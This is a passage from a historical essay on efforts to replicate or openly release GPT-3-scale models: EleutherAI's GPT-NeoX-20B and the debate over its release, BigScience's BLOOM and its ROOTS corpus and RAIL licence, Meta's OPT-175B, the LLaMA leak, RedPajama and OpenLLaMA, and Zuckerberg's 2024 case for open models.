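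Stronger examples come from studies that needed the training data as well as the weights. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured how much of their training text models repeat word for word. They could do this with GPT-Neo and GPT-J because the Pile was public. Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found in 2022 that GPT-J was much better at arithmetic with numbers that were common in the Pile. This matters for safety because it suggests that a model that appears to be reasoning may be partly remembering. Black and colleagues wanted to check whether GPT-3 and Meta's models had the same weakness but couldn't, since neither developer had published its training data. Even if OpenAI had released GPT-3's weights but kept the data private, as it did with GPT-2, neither study would have been possible on GPT-3.

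The argument that researchers needed very large models has held up less well. EleutherAI expected people to want the partly trained copies of GPT-NeoX-20B and offered them to anyone who asked, but by the end of 2022 it had received no serious requests. That December it released Pythia, a set of smaller models with between 19 million and 13 billion parameters, designed for studying how models change during training and with size. Within a week, two papers had cited Pythia and about a dozen people had got in touch. Researchers apparently valued a well-documented series of models more than a single big one.

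### Had the GPT-3 paper already done the damage?

EleutherAI also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 occurred when OpenAI published the paper, because it showed that the recipe was simple. In the group's words, "The only secret was that it was possible". Anyone who believed that models would keep improving with more compute could pay to train a similar one, and EleutherAI said that OpenAI itself had estimated its lead at six months at best. The group also assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors do more than 99% of the damage, and argued that if those actors can train their own models, keeping the weights private prevents little harm.

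The reaction to the paper complicates this. If the secret was that scaling works, OpenAI published it in May 2020, and by EleutherAI's account nearly the whole field was unimpressed. Many people apparently needed to use GPT-3, or see others use it, before they believed what the paper showed. Leahy would not have accepted this objection, since he said in 2022 that people at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind had understood the point very quickly, and these were the people with the money to act on it.

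EleutherAI cited six other large models to show that well-funded groups were catching up. Two, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's Turing-NLG, were older than the GPT-3 paper and much smaller than GPT-3, so they are not evidence that anyone had caught up with it. PanGu-α, built by a Chinese team, did reach GPT-3's size, and its paper was published in April 2021, eleven months after OpenAI's. That lead is nearly twice the six months EleutherAI quoted, but it is still short.

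The weakest step in EleutherAI's argument was its claim that if volunteers working in their free time could put together such a model, "then just about anyone can". The volunteers never built a model of GPT-3's size. Their experience supports the narrower claim that a wealthy company or state could copy GPT-3 from the paper. People with less money could not, so OpenAI's decision to withhold the weights made a real difference to them.

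The effect on misuse therefore depends on how much harm people with little funding do. It is plausible that a tiny, well-funded minority does nearly all the harm in state propaganda, but much less so in spam, scams and harassment, which need little money per attacker. Clark's account of GPT-2's successors supports this, because he thought abuse became widespread only when easy-to-use products reached everyone. Black and colleagues argued that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would mainly help people with little funding, since the leading companies already had better models. That makes it unlikely that the release sped up the leaders, but it also means that any misuse the release enabled would come from people who could not otherwise have had such a model.

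### Who should be allowed to use the models?

Black and colleagues found it curious that those who opposed releasing language models never proposed to stop using the models themselves. They took this to mean only that "other people should not use them", a position they declined to take seriously. They argued that companies and governments that can afford to train such models are far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual is. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI had called the fear of language models something close to "security theatre". It argued that a large company loses nothing by putting its model behind a paid API and claiming a contribution to safety, while cheap troll farms and social media algorithms do more damage. It also compared language models to Photoshop, noting that society had dealt with faked pictures without banning the software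 or research on it.

It is fair to call a company hypocritical for warning about misuse while selling access, but that doesn't make releasing the weights harmless. OpenAI could cut off an abusive API customer, whereas nobody could withdraw GPT-NeoX-20B from someone who had downloaded it. If companies and governments are the greater danger, that is a reason to supervise them too. Publishing the weights doesn't restrain them, because they already have better models.

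The argument is stronger when it concerns outside scrutiny. Black and colleagues pointed out that few people at the leading laboratories worked mainly on ethics or alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), and that outsiders who wanted to study GPT-3 had to pay for it without knowing what OpenAI had trained it on. EleutherAI's first retrospective added that profit-making companies have reasons to play down risks and discourage people from looking for flaws. An API alone cannot solve that problem, because the company still decides who may examine the model and how closely.

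### The limits the group set itself

EleutherAI never promised to publish everything. The group wrote that it would not release a model with, say, one quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a system might do. That is more than 5,000 times GPT-3's size, so the limit had no practical effect. But the same reasoning would rule out releasing a smaller model if it were so far beyond existing ones that its abilities were unknown. Black and colleagues likewise wrote that their case for release depended on the circumstances, particularly that the leading companies already had more powerful models.

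Leahy said in 2022 that the group had made at least two discoveries about improving models before anyone else and kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is made to reason step by step before it answers. The group later published it. But secrecy was hard to maintain on a server that anyone could join. Phang and colleagues acknowledged that EleutherAI thought carefully before releasing a model or dataset but could not examine every conversation in the same way, and had to trust its members' judgement.

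### Why the volunteers stopped at 20 billion

In July 2021 the group believed it had code that could train a 175-billion-parameter model, but it was waiting for hardware because a worldwide GPU shortage had delayed CoreWeave's cluster. When the cluster arrived, it was too small. Each of its 96 GPUs sustained 117 trillion operations per second during the training of GPT-NeoX-20B. By the rule of thumb given above, training GPT-3 took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, so the cluster would have needed about 325 days of uninterrupted work to repeat that training. The same calculation gives about 58 days for GPT-NeoX-20B. The actual run had started by the second week of November and ended in late January, a reasonable length for a job that crashed several times.

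Few volunteers could have kept an eleven-month run going. They had day jobs, and they drifted away from projects or handed in work late. Leahy complained that nobody would do boring work such as fixing bugs without pay. Biderman similarly concluded that EleutherAI was teaching people skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for nothing. After GPT-NeoX-20B came out, several leaders took jobs elsewhere, and the group went so quiet that members wondered whether it was finished. Wang and Gao both went to OpenAI, which had made GPT-3.

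A wish not to speed up the race to build more powerful AI is a weaker explanation for why EleutherAI stopped at 20 billion parameters. The group raised this concern when it published GPT-NeoX-20B, but it had planned a model of GPT-3's size from the start, and the reasons it gave for publishing a 20-billion-parameter model would also have applied to one with 175 billion. By early 2022 companies had described models with more than 500 billion parameters, so an open copy of GPT-3 would still have been well behind the leaders. The schedule of GPT-NeoX follows the supply of GPUs, though caution may have influenced what some members, especially Leahy, did afterwards.

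During 2022 the need for a volunteer-built GPT-3 also disappeared. GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest freely downloadable language model when it came out, but by the end of the year it was in a three-way tie for sixth place, and the largest was the size of the original GPT-3. Some EleutherAI members had helped build BLOOM, one of the larger models. The group wrote that it had trained large models because researchers needed hands-on access and nobody else was providing it, and that now that others were, it could get on with the research it had wanted to do all along.

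EleutherAI's decision to stop is better evidence of why it built the models than any account of its founding. If the volunteers had mainly wanted fame or fun, they could have kept trying to build the largest open model. Instead, they stopped soon after others released the kind of large open models whose absence they had objected to, although losing their leaders would have slowed them in any case. It seems very likely that EleutherAI would not have trained these models if OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights.

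It is doubtful that EleutherAI's volunteers spread GPT-3's abilities further than OpenAI would have by publishing the model. A release in 2020 would have given the public a 175-billion-parameter model, although few people could have run it. EleutherAI released a 20-billion-parameter model twenty months later, and the cheapest way to run it was on two high-end gaming cards or one professional card. EleutherAI's lasting contributions were things that OpenAI would probably have kept private even if it had released the model, especially the training data and the knowledge of how to train large models.

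### Critics among safety researchers

The most serious objections to EleutherAI came from people who shared its fears about AI. Nora Belrose, who led the group's interpretability work, complained in the second retrospective that too many people in alignment thought open models were bad for the world, either because they bring very powerful AI closer or because they might help the wrong people. Critics also argued that open models gave researchers trying to make systems safer no advantage over those trying to make them stronger. A project with thousands of enthusiastic members is also difficult to stop, even if its founders change their minds about publishing.

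These doubts affected EleutherAI's funding. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, rejected Leahy's application for money for the group. One of the fund's assessors later recalled that the project had looked mostly like research into making models more capable, and that the fund would have considered paying some of the same people to work on alignment. Open Philanthropy, a large foundation with similar concerns, later recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research.

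After a long interview with Leahy in 2022, one sympathetic writer tried to add up the group's effects on a scale where the GPT-3 paper scored −1. The total was between −1 and about +3.3. The individual scores were guesses, and the writer admitted that adding up ranges in this way was not valid. GPT-J scored between −0.4 and +0.2, while most of the positive total came from the people who had moved into alignment work and from the server where they met.

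If EleutherAI helped the leading companies, it probably did so through its data and its people. AI21 Labs confirmed to Black and colleagues that it had trained Jurassic-1, a closed model of about GPT-3's size, on the Pile, which EleutherAI's volunteers had built because OpenAI kept its own dataset private. Wang and Gao took what they had learned to OpenAI, although Gao went there to work on alignment. Black and colleagues had argued that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B would not speed up the leading companies, and they were probably right about the model's weights.

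Leahy accepted part of the criticism. He said in 2022 that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he did not think it was, and pointed to interpretability papers that had used it. He strongly disagreed with newer open-source groups that published everything as a matter of principle. By then he had left to start Conjecture, an alignment company that launched in March 2022. It keeps its research private unless it decides publishing is safe, and does not release models by default.

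Leahy later campaigned for limits on AI. Prometheus Root's online profile *Connor Leahy* lists *The Compendium* (2024), a book-length case that AI could cause human extinction, which he wrote with four others for readers without technical training. It also lists a 2024 TIME article in which he proposed regulating deepfakes first and then working towards oversight of the most advanced models. In a forum discussion collected under *All of Connor Leahy's Comments + Replies*, he blamed American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic for fuelling the race to build human-level AI, and said that others had since joined it.

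Leahy's views changed less than they seem to have. He had always said that the case for publishing depended on the particular model, and he had withheld his own copy of GPT-2. But EleutherAI had also called it infeasible to keep language models away from selected actors, and wrote that there was very little anyone could do to stop well-funded actors from acquiring them. Leahy now asks governments to restrain the best-funded developers, which makes sense only if they can be restrained.

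### EleutherAI in 2026

Biderman spent the summer of 2022 planning to turn the group into a proper institute, with help from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. It became a non-profit in early 2023. In 2026 EleutherAI has 15 full-time and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers, who still work together mainly on Discord. It reports more than 100 million model downloads and over 200 papers. It no longer tries to match the largest closed models. Its staff build openly licensed training data, including a successor to the Pile called the Common Pile, and study how models learn and how to test them.

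The group now emphasizes different reasons for its founding. In 2021 it wrote that safety research had always been a primary motivation. Its website now describes the original server as a place for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open, and says that in its early years the group provided access to large models when almost none were public. The newer account is closer to what early members said about themselves, since several joined for access or for fun. Purohit wrote that EleutherAI's interest in alignment led him to focus on AI safety for the first time.

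Safety is still one of the institute's three areas of work, along with open-source AI and the science of how models learn. Its safety work includes safeguards for open-weight models that survive when someone trains the model further on their own machine. When OpenAI advised the US government on open weights in 2024, it had also raised the problem that further training could undo safeguards.

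## BLOOM: a publicly funded answer

While EleutherAI was running short of GPUs and volunteers, a larger project called BigScience was preparing to train an open model the size of GPT-3. BigScience was a research workshop of about a thousand participants, which Hugging Face organised around a French public supercomputer. In July 2022 it released BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, and let anyone who accepted the licence download the weights.

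### A supercomputer looking for a use

In late 2020 and early 2021, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, held talks with Stéphane Requena and Pierre-François Lavallée. Requena was at GENCI, the agency that provides France's research supercomputers, and Lavallée was at IDRIS, the centre that operates one of them, Jean Zay. According to *BigScience*, the project's own case study (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three discussed what a cluster of nearly 2,700 GPUs could offer AI research and quickly settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters.

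In January 2021 this became a request for computing time. The applicants wanted researchers outside the richest American laboratories to be able to build and study a model about as large as GPT-3, and named openness, inclusion and responsibility as their values. The founding members were French laboratories, start-ups and larger companies. According to BigScience's *Short history*, they opened the project to researchers abroad after submitting the request.

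Public money paid for the computing, through a grant worth an estimated €3 million according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). Hugging Face paid for much of the rest. According to its *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, the company assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training and covered all infrastructure beyond Jean Zay's computing. It could afford this, having raised $100 million in May 2022, according to VentureBeat's *AI goes multilingual with Hugging Face's BLOOM large language model*. It also had a commercial interest, since a company that distributes open models gains when there are more of them.

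Engineers from Nvidia and Microsoft also helped. The training software combined code from both companies, and Microsoft's developers spent many weeks on the project's needs. Some Microsoft staff were helping to build a free alternative to GPT-3 even though Microsoft held the exclusive licence to it.

### Organising a thousand people

More than 1,200 people registered, but Akiki and colleagues could trace only 365 who had contributed directly to something the project released. They found contributors living in 38 countries. Hugging Face's announcement cited more than 70 countries and 250 institutions, counts that probably include people who signed up and did little.

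The participants formed working groups, which grew in number from 10 to 30 and covered data, model design, engineering, evaluation, ethics and law. They made decisions by consensus, mostly in writing so that people in distant time zones could take part. They also wrote an ethical charter. To stop disagreements over values from blocking it, they borrowed the Confucian principle of harmony, under which members could rank the shared values differently without rejecting any of them.

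BigScience never became a legal entity, so employees of technology companies could join without asking their managers to approve a formal partnership. But the project could not pay contributors or buy data licences. Making decisions by consensus was also difficult with a fixed slot on a supercomputer. When a deadline approached, Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem, and Akiki and colleagues thought it "far from certain" that the project would have succeeded without this help.

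They also admitted that far fewer people could have trained a multilingual model. The large membership served the project's aim of involving more kinds of people, such as lawyers, linguists and philosophers. A group that wanted only the weights could have managed with the grant, existing web data and a small engineering team.

### The reasons for building it

The first complaint in most of the project's documents is that a few companies had shut researchers out. Hugging Face opened its announcement by saying that universities, nonprofits and small companies struggled to create, study or even use large models. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on the model, begins the same way but gives two causes. Training cost more than most organisations could afford, and until recently developers had not released most of their large models. Publishing GPT-3's weights would have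 addressed the second cause but not the cost of training.

Transparency was another concern. CNRS, France's national research organisation, began its press release, *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, by calling large models "black boxes" whose details their makers keep private. Akiki and colleagues objected that companies trained these models without oversight from the research community or from the people the models might harm.

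The third reason concerns languages other than English. Le Scao and colleagues presented the dominance of English as one consequence of shutting most researchers out, but this reason shaped BLOOM's design more than the others did.

The students who copied GPT-2 thought OpenAI's caution was pointless, whereas Akiki and colleagues of BigScience thought the industry was not cautious enough and criticised its habit of "train first, ask questions later". BigScience is therefore poor evidence that withholding a model *for safety* provokes replication, though it is better evidence that private control does.

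### How much of it was a response to GPT-3?

GPT-3 was the project's yardstick. The grant request used GPT-3's size as a reference, and a workshop description published by Teratec, a French supercomputing forum, gave the project's main ambition as building in public a model on the scale of GPT-3, "OpenAI's proprietary solution". Hugging Face's engineers summed up BLOOM's architecture as "GPT3 w/ extras".

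But the founders also had aims that GPT-3's release would not have met. In slides from June 2021, Tunstall (2021) compared BigScience to the Large Hadron Collider, the CERN particle accelerator that more than 10,000 researchers have worked on, and asked whether language research should have similar collaborations. According to BigScience's *Introduction*, the founders expected to be judged ultimately on whether they had offered another way to run large science projects. The French government had its own interest in a success for its national AI strategy, and had commissioned the Jean Zay supercomputer in 2019, before GPT-3 existed.

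If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights in 2020, the case for spending public money on a model of the same size would have been weaker, because researchers could have studied GPT-3 directly. But they would still have had a largely English model and no access to its training data, so BigScience would probably have gone ahead in some form, perhaps with a smaller model. EleutherAI, by contrast, would probably not have trained its models at all.

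### The ROOTS corpus

The project's members built their own training corpus, ROOTS, which contains 1.6 terabytes of text from 498 datasets, in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) has many co-authors, including Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Aaron Gokaslan, who had reconstructed GPT-2's data as a student.

Gokaslan's earlier dataset had followed OpenAI in treating a link on Reddit as a sign that a page was worth including. BigScience rejected this method. Le Scao and colleagues cited research finding that models trained on data chosen this way favoured American views. They also cited a filter meant to remove pornography that had removed text by gay and Black Americans. They wanted people who knew each language to choose its sources.

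BLOOM's language list began with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and grew on the advice of language communities. Any three fluent participants could then add another language if they promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. Volunteers found 252 sources at a series of events, and fluent speakers set the thresholds for filtering out spam and other text not written by humans for humans. Even so, 38% of the corpus came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages, because hand-picked sources could not supply enough text for a model of BLOOM's size.

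The corpus covers its 46 languages unevenly. English makes up about 30% of the text, simplified Chinese 16%, French 13% and Spanish 11%. The Niger-Congo languages, which include Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof, are nearly half of the 46 but account for only about 0.4 gigabytes, or less than a thirtieth of 1% of the text. Chitumbuka, spoken in Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, less text than many novels.

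BigScience could legally pass on only 223 of the 498 datasets, and asked researchers to apply for the rest. BLOOM therefore does not quite meet the strict definition of open source. Le Scao and colleagues called it an "open-access" model.

### Why 176 billion parameters

Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, explain how the project chose BLOOM's size. The grant gave the project 52 machines with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each for 18 weeks. The team kept four machines as spares and planned to use the remaining 384 GPUs. Assuming that each GPU would do 100 trillion useful operations per second, and allowing a margin for breakdowns, they expected about 3.9 × 10²³ operations, about 23% more than OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

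They then applied the usual rule of thumb for training compute, C = 6ND, with N parameters and D tokens. They wanted D to be between 300 and 400 billion, at the high end for models of this size, so that there would be enough training text in the rarer languages. With C fixed, N had to be roughly 160 to 200 billion. They tested 20 designs in that range and shortlisted three, two with 178 billion parameters and one with 176 billion. They chose the 176-billion design because it ran about 3% faster than the next fastest.

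BLOOM's founders had asked for enough computing to train a model like GPT-3. The project had slightly more compute and text than OpenAI, so the same formula led to nearly the same size, without anyone simply copying GPT-3's number.

BLOOM was probably the wrong size, because BigScience had copied GPT-3's ratio of parameters to training text, which was going out of date. While the project was under way, researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann published new estimates of how to divide compute between parameters and text. For BigScience's budget, they implied a model of 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Such a model would also have needed much less compute to run. The project could not have followed this advice fully, because ROOTS held only about 341 billion tokens, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text to BLOOM's training.

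In the same experiments, the architecture group trained a 13-billion-parameter model on English web pages from OSCAR. It scored below a model on OpenAI's API that the group believed had only 6.7 billion parameters. The group blamed the quality of its data but could not check this, because OpenAI had not published its own.

### Training the model

Training was difficult even though the design was known. Hugging Face's engineers spent several months on a trial model with 104 billion parameters, which the company called "a complete failure". It used a 16-bit number format that cannot represent values above about 65,000, and training broke down when values exceeded that limit. For BLOOM, the engineers switched to another 16-bit format, supported by the newer A100 GPUs, that has a far wider range but less precision.

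The final run lasted 117 days, from 11 March to 6 July 2022. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare machines took over automatically, and the software saved a copy of the model every three hours. EleutherAI's cluster had a quarter as many GPUs as BigScience's. The final run produced about 37% of the carbon emissions from BigScience's computing on Jean Zay, and trial runs, testing and other work produced the rest. If emissions are a fair guide to computing, the whole effort used nearly three times as much computing as the final run.

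### The Responsible AI License

BigScience published BLOOM's weights under a new licence, the Responsible AI License (RAIL). Anyone may use the model free of charge, including for business, but the licence forbids 13 kinds of use that the project considered harmful. These restrictions also apply to models that other people make from BLOOM by further training or distillation. The source code has an open-source licence without such limits. Le Scao and colleagues described RAIL as a balance between unrestricted access and responsible use.

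This was a third position, between OpenAI's supervised API and EleutherAI's case for publishing. BigScience gave up technical control and relied on the law.

Such terms are hard to enforce. Someone who runs BLOOM on private hardware leaves no record with its makers, and machine-written spam does not show which model wrote it. A copyright holder who did find a violation would have to identify the person responsible and sue, probably in another country. BigScience also had no legal entity, so it is unclear who would have sued. A person running a fraud already risks prosecution, so breaching the licence adds little legal risk.

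The RAIL licence has more influence over companies that have a reputation to protect and can be sued. A cloud provider that hosts BLOOM, for example, has a reason to respect the terms and act on complaints. The licence can discourage such companies from deploying the model for a forbidden purpose, but it cannot replace the ability to cut off an abusive user's access. The main practical obstacle to misusing BLOOM in 2022 was the hardware needed to run it.

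### How BLOOM compared

The best independent comparison came from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM, 2022), a benchmark that tested models from many developers on the same tasks. It measured accuracy, robustness, fairness and other qualities. In its English tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, BLOOM was roughly as accurate as the original GPT-3, but less accurate than OpenAI's InstructGPT and OPT-175B, the model of the same size that Meta had trained in parallel. BLOOM was among the best models for fairness, and its output was slightly more toxic than average.

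BigScience's own English tests were more favorable to BLOOM. With one worked example, BLOOM matched or beat OPT-175B on every task the team tried. But on most of those tasks both models' average scores were close to random guessing, so the result is weak evidence of which was better, and HELM deserves more weight.

Training on many languages probably reduced BLOOM's accuracy in English somewhat. CNRS claimed that combining languages often gives better results than training on one, but in the architecture group's experiment, a small model trained on 13 languages averaged 38.6% on a set of English tasks, against 41.7% for one trained only on English. Guessing would have scored 33.3%. Larger models handle many languages better, but the group still warned of a significant loss in English.

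BLOOM was stronger in other languages. It summarised articles better than OPT-175B, whose training data was mostly English. It translated between widely used languages about as well as, and often better than, a specialised translation system from Meta, though that system had only 615 million parameters. Its translations between Swahili and Yoruba were nearly useless, as the tiny amount of text in African languages in ROOTS would suggest.

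BLOOM can be compared with EleutherAI's models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model writes programs, and the tester runs them. The table gives the share of problems each model solves with one attempt and with 100, where one correct program is enough.

| Model | Parameters | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J-6B | 6 billion | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 15.4% | 41.2% |
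| BLOOM | 176 billion | 15.5% | 55.5% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |

Size alone was a poor measure of what an open model could do. Given one attempt at each programming problem, BLOOM did no better than a model a ninth of its size. Codex, which OpenAI had trained further on code, solved nearly twice as many problems as BLOOM with a fraction of the parameters.

BLOOM thus matched the 2020 version of GPT-3 in English about two years after OpenAI had put that model on its API, and by then OpenAI was selling a better one. BLOOM also gave the public a downloadable model of this size with documented data in Spanish, Arabic, French and many other languages, which OpenAI had never done. Hugging Face said that no one had previously built a model with more than 100 billion parameters for most of these languages.

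### Who used it, and what followed

Anyone could download BLOOM, whereas Meta offered OPT-175B only to researchers for non-commercial work, as MultiLingual's *BigScience launches open-source LLM, BLOOM* pointed out. But the weights filled 329 gigabytes, and Hugging Face suggested running the model on eight A100 GPUs in its announcement. The company also offered a hosted version for people without that hardware, so many who tried BLOOM used it on someone else's machines, much as they would have used GPT-3.

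It is hard to establish how many people that was. CoreWeave, which had supplied EleutherAI's GPUs, offered customers a way to run BLOOM on its cloud and contrasted the model with GPT-3, which it said had been restricted from public access. The chip company Habana adapted its software to run BLOOM on eight of its processors. Both companies evidently expected demand, but they were advertising their own products. BigScience also trained five smaller versions, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, which far more people could run.

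The developers next trained BLOOM on 83 datasets of tasks with written instructions, in 46 languages. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, could follow instructions without worked examples. Without them, BLOOM had scored close to guessing on several multilingual tests. By late 2022 the workshop had also produced at least 16 papers besides those on BLOOM and ROOTS, and had led to a consortium with European Commission funding to build models that handle both speech and text.

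The workshop led to two projects. BigLAM works with the collections of libraries, archives and museums. BigCode builds open models for programming, where Codex had most clearly outperformed BLOOM.

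## Meta's open models and its partial return to closed ones

Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022, nearly two months after BigScience began training BLOOM, a model of almost the same size. OPT-175B has 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described their goal as replicating the performance and sizes of OpenAI's models. None of the earlier groups had both such an explicit aim and so much money.

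Zhang and colleagues complained that the public could at best pay to use large models through an API, while only a few rich laboratories had the weights. They wrote that this restriction had held back work on known problems such as bias and toxic output. They also wanted the whole research community to decide what counts as harm, which it could do only if it had models to study.

### OPT-175B and its logbook

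The team closely followed OpenAI's published design and settings and came close to GPT-3's results. On 16 standard tests without worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten and did worse on three. Both developers' models scored too erratically on the other three to compare. With worked examples, OPT-175B did somewhat worse than GPT-3.

OPT-175B also had some of the same faults as GPT-3, in a slightly worse form. In a test that pairs a stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one, OPT-175B favoured the stereotyped sentence 69.5% of the time and GPT-3 67.2%. OPT-175B also produced toxic text more often, probably because its training data included many unmoderated Reddit discussions. Zhang and colleagues knew of ways to reduce these problems but didn't use them, because their main goal was to replicate GPT-3. They thought it was too early to use the model commercially.

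Meta's most unusual release was the team's logbook, a daily record of the training. The run used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs, about ten times as many as EleutherAI had. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and take more than 100 machines out of service. Sometimes the model's errors suddenly grew, and the engineers had to return to an earlier saved copy and lower the learning rate. Research papers usually leave out such problems and fixes, so EleutherAI and BigScience had learned many of them by trial and error.

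Meta was less open with the weights. Anyone could download the versions with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest one and accept a licence that ruled out commercial use. The team wanted people to measure the model's limitations before anyone built products on it. This caution was closer to OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-3 than to EleutherAI's.

Zhang and colleagues also argued that sharing OPT-175B would avoid the carbon emissions of further replications. They estimated that developing it had caused a seventh of GPT-3's emissions. BigScience still completed its own model, BLOOM, that July. It wanted a multilingual model that anyone could use, while OPT-175B was an English model available only to approved researchers.

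If OpenAI had published GPT-3's weights, Meta would have had little reason to train a copy with the same number of parameters. But the copy reached few people beyond the researchers Meta approved, and most of them could not have run so large a model without expensive hardware.

### LLaMA and its leak

Meta's next language models changed that. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) presented four models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Hoffmann's group had found, too late for BLOOM, that developers should train smaller models on more text, and the LLaMA team started from that finding.

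Hoffmann's method gives the cheapest model to train, but a developer trains a model once and pays to run it every time someone uses it. It can therefore make sense to train a small model on far more text than Hoffmann's group recommended. That group had suggested 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion parameters, but Touvron and colleagues found that a model with 7 billion parameters was still improving after a trillion tokens.

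The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA did better on most tests than GPT-3, which has 13 times as many parameters. By the rule of thumb for training compute, training it took about 7.8 × 10²² operations, a quarter of GPT-3's total. It could run on a single GPU. It solved 15.8% of the HumanEval programming problems with one attempt, about as many as BLOOM. The 65-billion-parameter version solved 23.7%, fewer than OpenAI's Codex.

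Most of these comparisons were with the 2020 version of GPT-3, and OpenAI had already launched ChatGPT by the time LLaMA was released in February 2023. LLaMA was still the first open effort to improve on GPT-3's efficiency as well as approach its scores.

Meta trained LLaMA only on publicly available data, which Touvron and colleagues said made the work "compatible with open-sourcing". Meta still gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. According to the survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024), the code had an open-source licence but the models were for research only, which ruled out commercial use.

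About a week after the announcement, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a download that users pass directly to one another, so Meta could no longer choose who had the model. On 10 March, two weeks after the announcement, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on text from one of OpenAI's models to follow instructions.

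Solaiman had warned that gated downloads are unreliable because researchers share files, and the LLaMA leak is the best-known example. The leak was important because LLaMA was efficient enough for hobbyists to run and alter at home, whereas few people could have used leaked weights for OPT-175B. Together, the two papers show how a small improvement in training can do more to spread a capability than a change in release policy.

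It is harder to say that OpenAI's secrecy caused this. Touvron and colleagues wanted to "democratize" access to language models and criticised other developers for relying on private data. But they were also competing with Google and DeepMind to make the most efficient model, a goal they would have had even if GPT-3 had been free to download. DeepMind's published scaling results probably influenced LLaMA more than OpenAI's decision to withhold its weights did.

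### New copies to escape a licence

After the leak, anyone willing to ignore Meta's terms could get LLaMA. The restriction therefore mainly affected companies that respected the terms and anyone who wanted to publish a product built on the model. Some of them set out to replicate LLaMA.

In April 2023 Together, a company that rents out computing for AI, and several research groups published RedPajama, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. They wanted a reproduction of LLaMA that people could use commercially, so they followed the list of data sources in Meta's paper, where Touvron and colleagues had given the share of each. Web pages from the Common Crawl archive made up 67% of LLaMA's training data and a second, ready-made web collection 15%. The rest came from computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and question-and-answer sites.

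Xinyang Geng and Hao Liu, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used RedPajama to train a series of models called OpenLLaMA. By June they had published versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. In their own tests, the models did about as well as Meta's originals on most tasks. Google's research programme, which had lent chips to Leahy and EleutherAI, supplied part of the computing.

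RedPajama and OpenLLaMA are strong evidence that restricting a model can lead others to replicate it. Their makers needed a copy only because of LLaMA's licence, and they could build one quickly because Meta had published the recipe. But the makers were not trying to get around a safety precaution, and their work added little to what the public could already do. It offered a more permissive licence and, with RedPajama, training data that others could inspect and reuse. The work would have been much harder if Meta had disclosed as little about LLaMA's training data as OpenAI did about GPT-4's a few weeks later.

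Meta removed most of the reason for these copies in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 and allowed commercial use. The main exception was that any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Only a handful of rivals were that big, so the clause protected Meta's competitive position without affecting ordinary developers.

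### Zuckerberg's case for open models

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a letter alongside Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. He argued that releasing models openly was good for Meta and for everyone else.

Zuckerberg's first business argument was that he did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor's closed model in the way its apps depend on Apple, which sets the rules for apps on its phones. He expected outside developers to improve Llama and build tools for it. He also noted that when Meta published its data-centre designs, suppliers standardised on them, which saved the company billions of dollars. Publishing Llama would cost Meta little, because, as Fortune (2025) quoted him, "Releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue". OpenAI, by contrast, earns part of its income by selling access to its models.

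He argued that open models would help everyone else by spreading the benefits of AI and keeping power from concentrating in a few companies. He also considered them safer, because many people could examine them and large institutions with more computing power could hold off small attackers using the same technology. In his view, closing American models would not keep them from China, because its spies could steal the files.

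The research argument in the 2024 letter was close to Zhang and colleagues' case for OPT. The argument about rivals' power was different because it would hold even if researchers already had all the access they needed. It also more convincingly explains why a company would spend so much on something it then gives away.

Zuckerberg's safety arguments were weaker. Outside scrutiny can find flaws, but Meta cannot fix them in copies that people have already downloaded. His point about espionage shows that secrecy may fail against a capable government, and EleutherAI had said much the same about well-funded actors. But publishing a model gives it to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it, whereas theft might give it to only one government.

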